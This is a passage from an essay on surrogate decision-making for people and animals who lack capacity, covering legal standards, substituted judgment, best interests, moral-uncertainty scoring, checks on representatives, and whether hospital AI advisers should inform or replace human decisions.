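The patient's own instructions, such as an advance directive, come first. If no instructions cover the case, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, and if she doesn't know enough about the patient for that, she decides based on the patient's best interests. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for American states to adopt, contains a recent version of this ranking. Utah has adopted the act, and the Utah Code's *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (2025) took effect on 1 January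 2026.

Under the Act, a surrogate must follow the patient's directive and any other goals, preferences and wishes that she knows or can reasonably find out. If these don't settle the matter, she decides according to the patient's best interest. She must then give "primary consideration" to what the patient is communicating now, with or without words, and also consider the patient's values and the risks and benefits. For example, according to the commission's official comment, if a patient shows pain during a treatment, the surrogate should weigh that when deciding whether the treatment is good for him. If he enjoys an activity, she should consider whether her choice would stop him from doing it.

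The woman with the bad hip left no instructions and has no goals concerning surgery, so her sister would have to use the best-interest standard for every serious decision. Ranking the standards doesn't help when only one applies. The Act also doesn't specify how much more weight a "primary" consideration should get than the others, so two surrogates could both follow it and disagree about the operation.

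It isn't even clear at which step her pulling away should count. The commission's comment allows preferences that a patient expresses after losing capacity to count at the earlier step, along with those expressed before. If pulling away from a needle expresses a preference about the operation, her sister has to refuse surgery. If it expresses only a preference about needles, her sister should consider it but can still agree to surgery. The Act gives no guidance on infants or animals, because it covers only adults and emancipated minors.

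### Three ways of combining them

In 2010 Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed merging the steps into the substituted interests model. The surrogate asks what would be best for this particular patient, and the patient's values and wishes help to determine the answer. She no longer has to claim to know what the patient would have chosen, or forget who he was when she considers his interests. *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* says that whether the model serves patients better or makes things easier for surrogates "will need to be studied".

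*Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) proposes a version of substituted judgment called the "endorsed life" approach. The surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, even if she would have chosen differently. Suppose an unconscious woman needs antibiotics through a drip, and she always refused injections. If her religion taught that needles violate something sacred, the surrogate should refuse the drip. If she had a phobia that she regretted and never managed to overcome, the surrogate should accept it, although she would have said no. This approach avoids repeating a patient's mistakes on her behalf. It also allows for several acceptable answers, because the life somebody values often doesn't settle what she should do. For example, a surrogate choosing her socks doesn't need to work out which pair she would have picked.

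According to Phillips and Wendler, the two approaches can lead to different decisions for a Jehovah's Witness who wanted a life without blood products. The endorsed life approach rules out a transfusion. Under substituted interests, the surrogate weighs his objection against the years he would gain, so she might refuse a transfusion for an old man but accept one for a young man. Sulmasy and Snyder replied that Phillips and Wendler had misrepresented them, and that the approaches were so similar that a second name would only confuse people.

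The difference is large for the woman with the hip. Phillips and Wendler limit their approach to people who were once competent because, as the needle example shows, they need to know whether the patient endorsed or regretted her fear. This woman has no opinion about her fear. Substituted interests does apply to her, but she has no considered values to draw on, so it becomes a best-interests judgment that includes her tastes and attachments, the kind of judgment Lady Hale had already asked for.

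The philosopher Daniel Brudney proposes that surrogates try to continue the life the patient actually led, and balance this against other considerations. His proposal can be applied even to patients who never reflected on their lives. Phillips and Wendler object that a man who regularly lost his temper and ignored his family's interests might have regretted it every time. The proposal has a worse problem with beings who never chose how they lived. Joseph Saikewicz had spent more than fifty years in institutions, and a battery hen has spent her life in a cage, but neither history is a reason to keep them there.

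Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues suggest in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026) that AI predictions of patients' preferences could support best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. They think the predictions could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. They are partly responding to the complaint that predictors rely on impersonal information. That complaint has less force for best-interests decisions, because doctors already use general evidence about what helps people to judge a patient's interests.

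But calling the prediction an input doesn't ensure that doctors will treat it as one. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that they might feel bound by a prediction of what the patient would want, because courts have ranked substituted judgment above best interests. For the woman with the hip, the prediction would be based on people who could answer surveys, so it could mislead her doctors even as one input among several. A program that predicted how she would react to the ward would be more useful to them.

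### Leeway and what deciding costs relatives

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it. Many people seem to care a good deal about who makes it. In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) asked 503 Americans aged 50 or over whether they would want to join each of four imaginary dementia studies if they lost capacity, and how much freedom a close relative should have to go against that answer. Depending on the study, 57 to 71 percent would give at least some freedom, but only 9 to 16 percent would give complete freedom. Some participants attended a day of talks and discussion about the ethics of such research, which made them more willing to give leeway in three of the four cases, so they weren't giving it just because they hadn't thought about it.

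People were also more willing to accept an override that kept them out. Of those who wanted to take part, 74 to 81 percent would let a relative keep them out, but only 36 to 43 percent of those who didn't want to take part would let a relative sign them up.

Others are stricter. In *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*, 21 of 44 residents of long-term care homes wanted their families to follow their directions exactly. Ten were comfortable with departures, especially if following the directions would cause the family undue suffering. *Admission to intensive care* (2026) reports that most older patients want their relatives involved and trust them greatly, even though relatives often predict patients' wishes poorly. The Uniform Law Commission's standard form has a section where people can choose to give their representative leeway.

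Relatives who make decisions for a patient often find it painful. David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, and HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports that the effects can last for months or years. At least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally, according to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, most often from stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided rightly. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. Knowing what the patient wanted was the most common source of relief. Pallimed's *The trauma of surrogacy* (2011), a summary for clinicians, adds that the role was especially traumatic for people who hadn't wanted it. More recently, *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* cited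 rates of regret as high as 73 percent among surrogates in adult intensive care.

Leeway is a kind of permission, so a being who can't authorise anyone can't give it. The woman with the hip never has, and her sister's authority rests instead on the law and on how well the sister knows her. A court therefore has more reason to examine the sister's decision than that of a husband whose wife told him to use his judgment. An AI would have even less claim to deference, since people who trust a daughter to overrule them haven't said they would trust a program to do so.

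The difference between keeping people out of research and signing them up may be a better guide. If people generally care more about having their refusals respected than their acceptances, a representative without permission should be more reluctant to override a being's objection than to turn down something it seems to accept. But the people in the survey were thinking about research, which mostly helps others, and they might feel differently about an operation that would end years of pain.

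Her sister also can't take comfort in knowing what the woman wanted. An AI could ease her burden by organising the evidence, and perhaps by explaining that more than one choice is defensible. Letting the AI decide would spare the sister some guilt, but the woman might lose the attention of the person who understands her best.

### Scoring the operation under every standard

A hospital that isn't sure which standard is right could try using all of them. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have discussed a simple method for this. You decide how much credence, or confidence, to put in each theory, score every option under each one, and pick the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose the woman could have the operation or rely on painkillers and a wheelchair, and the hospital's AI uses these invented scores out of 100:

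| Standard | Credence | Operation | Painkillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reflective people would want for her | 10% | 70 | 60 |
| What she would choose if she could | 20% | 60 | 50 |
| What is best for her | 45% | 80 | 50 |
| What she shows she wants now | 25% | 20 | 70 |

The totals are

Operation: 0.10 × 70 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 60

Painkillers: 0.10 × 60 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.45 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 56

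The AI recommends the operation. But if it shifted five percentage points of credence from what is best for her to what she wants now, the totals would be equal, and with any larger shift it would recommend painkillers. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much about the standards while agreeing on every fact about her.

The most serious objection to this method is that the scores have no common scale. The operation scores 30 points higher than painkillers on what is good for her and 50 points lower on what she shows she wants, but we have no basis for treating a point of benefit as equal to a point of wanting. If each point of wanting counted as much as 1.4 points of anything else, painkillers would score higher overall. We can't find the right weighting by studying her hip or her behaviour. Some people would also refuse to supply a score at all. The UN committee holds that nobody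 should trade an adult's will against her supposed interests, so it would object to giving her will even a high score.

You could avoid the problem by following only the standard you trust most, but then the recommendation would depend on how finely somebody divided the list of standards, which it shouldn't. Here the most trusted standard is best interests, so she has the operation. If the AI instead lists two theories of what is best for her separately, hedonism and an objective list, with 22.5 percent each, then what she wants now becomes the most trusted standard, at 25 percent, and she gets painkillers. Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates for each theory bargain, doesn't need a common scale in the same way, but it does need a rule for what happens if the delegates can't agree.

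Another reason to doubt the scores for what she would choose, 60 and 50, is that they don't measure anything if there is no fact about her choice. If we leave that standard out and scale up the other credences, the operation scores 60 and painkillers score 57.5, so the recommendation doesn't change in this case.

Such a calculation can still be used to show which judgments a recommendation depends on, and to test whether a better plan would depend on them less. Suppose the staff give her a sedative at home, let her sister stay until she is asleep, and only then put in the drip. If this raises the operation's score for what she wants now from 20 to 45, its total rises to 66.25. The AI would then have to shift almost 19 percentage points of credence, instead of five, before painkillers scored as high as the operation. Making the operation less frightening could be a better use of time than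 refining the credences.

### Checks on representatives

Someone also has to make sure that the representative is on the patient's side. In court, this is often the job of a guardian ad litem, whom the judge appoints to look after someone's interests in a single case. Saikewicz's guardian, for example, argued against chemotherapy. If a hospital's AI recommended surgery for the woman, a person or a separate system could do the same job. That reviewer would need access to her and to the original notes, because the hospital AI's summary might leave out the evidence against surgery.

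In England, the health service must generally bring in an independent advocate when a patient without capacity faces serious treatment and has no family or friends to consult. For older patients in this position, the American Geriatrics Society advises staff to search for possible surrogates whom nobody has identified, and to work as a team to piece together what the patient would prefer (Farrell et al., 2016). An AI could help with the search. If it found no one, it should alert an advocate who can visit the patient, and should not treat the lack of a recorded surrogate as permission to decide.

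Other rules deal with conflicts of interest. Under the Uniform Law Commission's Act, people who own or work for a patient's nursing home can't be her default surrogate unless they are family. The Act also sets a fixed order of relatives, partly because surrogates act as a check on doctors, who might otherwise choose one who agreed with them. The Utah Code (2025) does allow a physician to serve as default surrogate in some cases, and to rely on an ethics committee's view of the patient's best interest when nobody knows her wishes. A hospital that buys an AI, writes its instructions and pays for the treatment has much the same conflict as a doctor who picks the surrogate. Its AI can advise on the woman's care but shouldn't also count as her representative.

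The Act also lets patients reject a surrogate, even if they lack capacity and do so without words. If the woman screamed whenever a certain cousin came near, that might disqualify him. She can't reject software she doesn't know exists, which is a good reason to keep a person she can reject between her and the software.

Courts are strictest about treatments that are invasive or hard to reverse. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment*, a guide to Massachusetts law, explains that outside emergencies, only a judge may authorise treatments such as sterilisation or antipsychotic drugs for someone without capacity. The patient has a right to a lawyer, and the state pays if she is poor. The judge must give detailed written reasons and approve a specific treatment plan, which for drugs includes a range of doses. Somebody must monitor the treatment, and the order must have an expiry date.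 A patient who takes the pills willingly still gets a hearing, because the law doesn't treat her acceptance as meaningful consent.

The guide describes the standard of proof in Massachusetts as a "heightened" form of the ordinary one, under which a claim need only be more likely than not. New York's judges asked for clear and convincing evidence before they let Brother Fox's respirator go. There is a simple argument for asking for more when a mistake would be worse. Suppose wrongly treating a patient is k times as bad as wrongly leaving her untreated, and p is the probability that treatment is right. Treating her makes sense only if

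p > k / (k + 1)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the judge need only be more than 50 percent sure. If wrongly sterilising a woman is nine times as bad as wrongly not doing so, the judge should be more than 90 percent sure before approving it. Developers could build such thresholds into an AI, but they would have to choose k and allow for the fact that not operating can also be irreversible. If the woman waits too long for surgery on her hip, it may become impossible to repair.

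The Uniform Law Commission's Act includes a rule of this sort for people with long-term disabilities who routinely use a feeding tube or ventilator without objecting. If the person needs the device, a surrogate generally can't have it withdrawn unless the person authorised this or their health has permanently and severely declined. An AI could follow the same rule and treat years of getting on well with a ventilator as evidence for continuing, whatever most survey respondents say about living on one.

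Some checks would need changing for an AI. Writing detailed findings makes a judge slow down and look at the evidence, but a language model can produce pages of findings for either conclusion in seconds. It would be better to require that each finding link to a dated observation that someone else can check. Monitoring and expiry dates carry over more easily. A recommendation about the woman's hip could lapse after three months, or as soon as she started walking less.

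All this depends on someone being able to tell when a representative has gone wrong. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope (2010) explains that replacing a surrogate requires evidence that the surrogate's decision contradicts the patient's instructions, known preferences and best interests, and that hospitals often can't show this. It is even harder to show for someone who never gave instructions, so an AI could misrepresent that person for years without contradicting anything on record.

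### One mistake, repeated

A sister who misreads silence as comfort harms one woman, but a widely used model with the same fault could harm everyone it represents. Suppose a thousand patients go quiet when they are in severe pain. If each has a different surrogate with an independent 10 percent chance of misreading the silence, about a hundred patients will suffer for it, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If one model represents all thousand and has a 10 percent chance of having learned to read silence as comfort, the expected number is still a hundred, but the actual number will be either zero or a thousand.

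The model's mistake would also be harder to notice. When surrogates disagree, a nurse who moves between wards may wonder why one silent patient gets morphine and another doesn't. If the model treats every silent patient alike, its consistency could look like quality. A second opinion from the same model wouldn't help much, and neither would a guardian ad litem who used it to prepare the case. Even models from different companies may share errors if they learned from the same texts.

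People can share mistakes too, as surgeons did about newborns' pain. A developer can correct a model's error everywhere within days, but only after someone discovers it, and these patients can't complain. Hospitals would therefore need to keep some assessments independent of the model, for example by having carers record their own judgment before they see its recommendation.

### Whether humans should keep deciding

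Anima International's 2026 essay assumes that humans will eventually leave decisions about animals to AI, because involving people would only make the decisions worse. A reader objected in the comments that AI could show people where their values conflict and give them the information to reconsider, but people should decide whether to change those values.

The author accepted that judging values differs from answering checkable questions, but he saw no sharp line between them. He expected people to give up control over both out of habit, even if they officially remained in charge. He had assumed this partly because his readers, who work on animal welfare, probably can't prevent it, but he admitted that he might be giving up too easily. The reader answered that habitual deference is a problem of human behaviour that education and training could address. She also asked who would oversee the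 checking.

Both of them have a point about the woman with the hip. An AI might come to judge whether she is in pain better than any doctor, and a doctor who overruled it on a hunch could leave her suffering. Its judgment of how much present terror is worth how many years of comfort can't be checked the way its judgment of her pain can. But the AI gives the doctor a single recommendation to operate that combines both judgments, and after agreeing with a few hundred good recommendations, he may stop considering the two separately. The judge in Saikewicz's case gave up his own inclination and deferred to human experts within one hearing.

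Human control also doesn't put the woman in charge, let alone a hen. Humans built the battery cages, so the reader's position protects animals only if people use their control better than they have so far. The main advantage of human control is that a judge can question a human decision-maker and replace her if necessary. That requires her to actually make the decisions. A hospital could test this by occasionally including a plainly bad recommendation in a training exercise, such as surgery on the wrong hip or a plan that ignores a patient's obvious distress, and counting how many doctors approve it.
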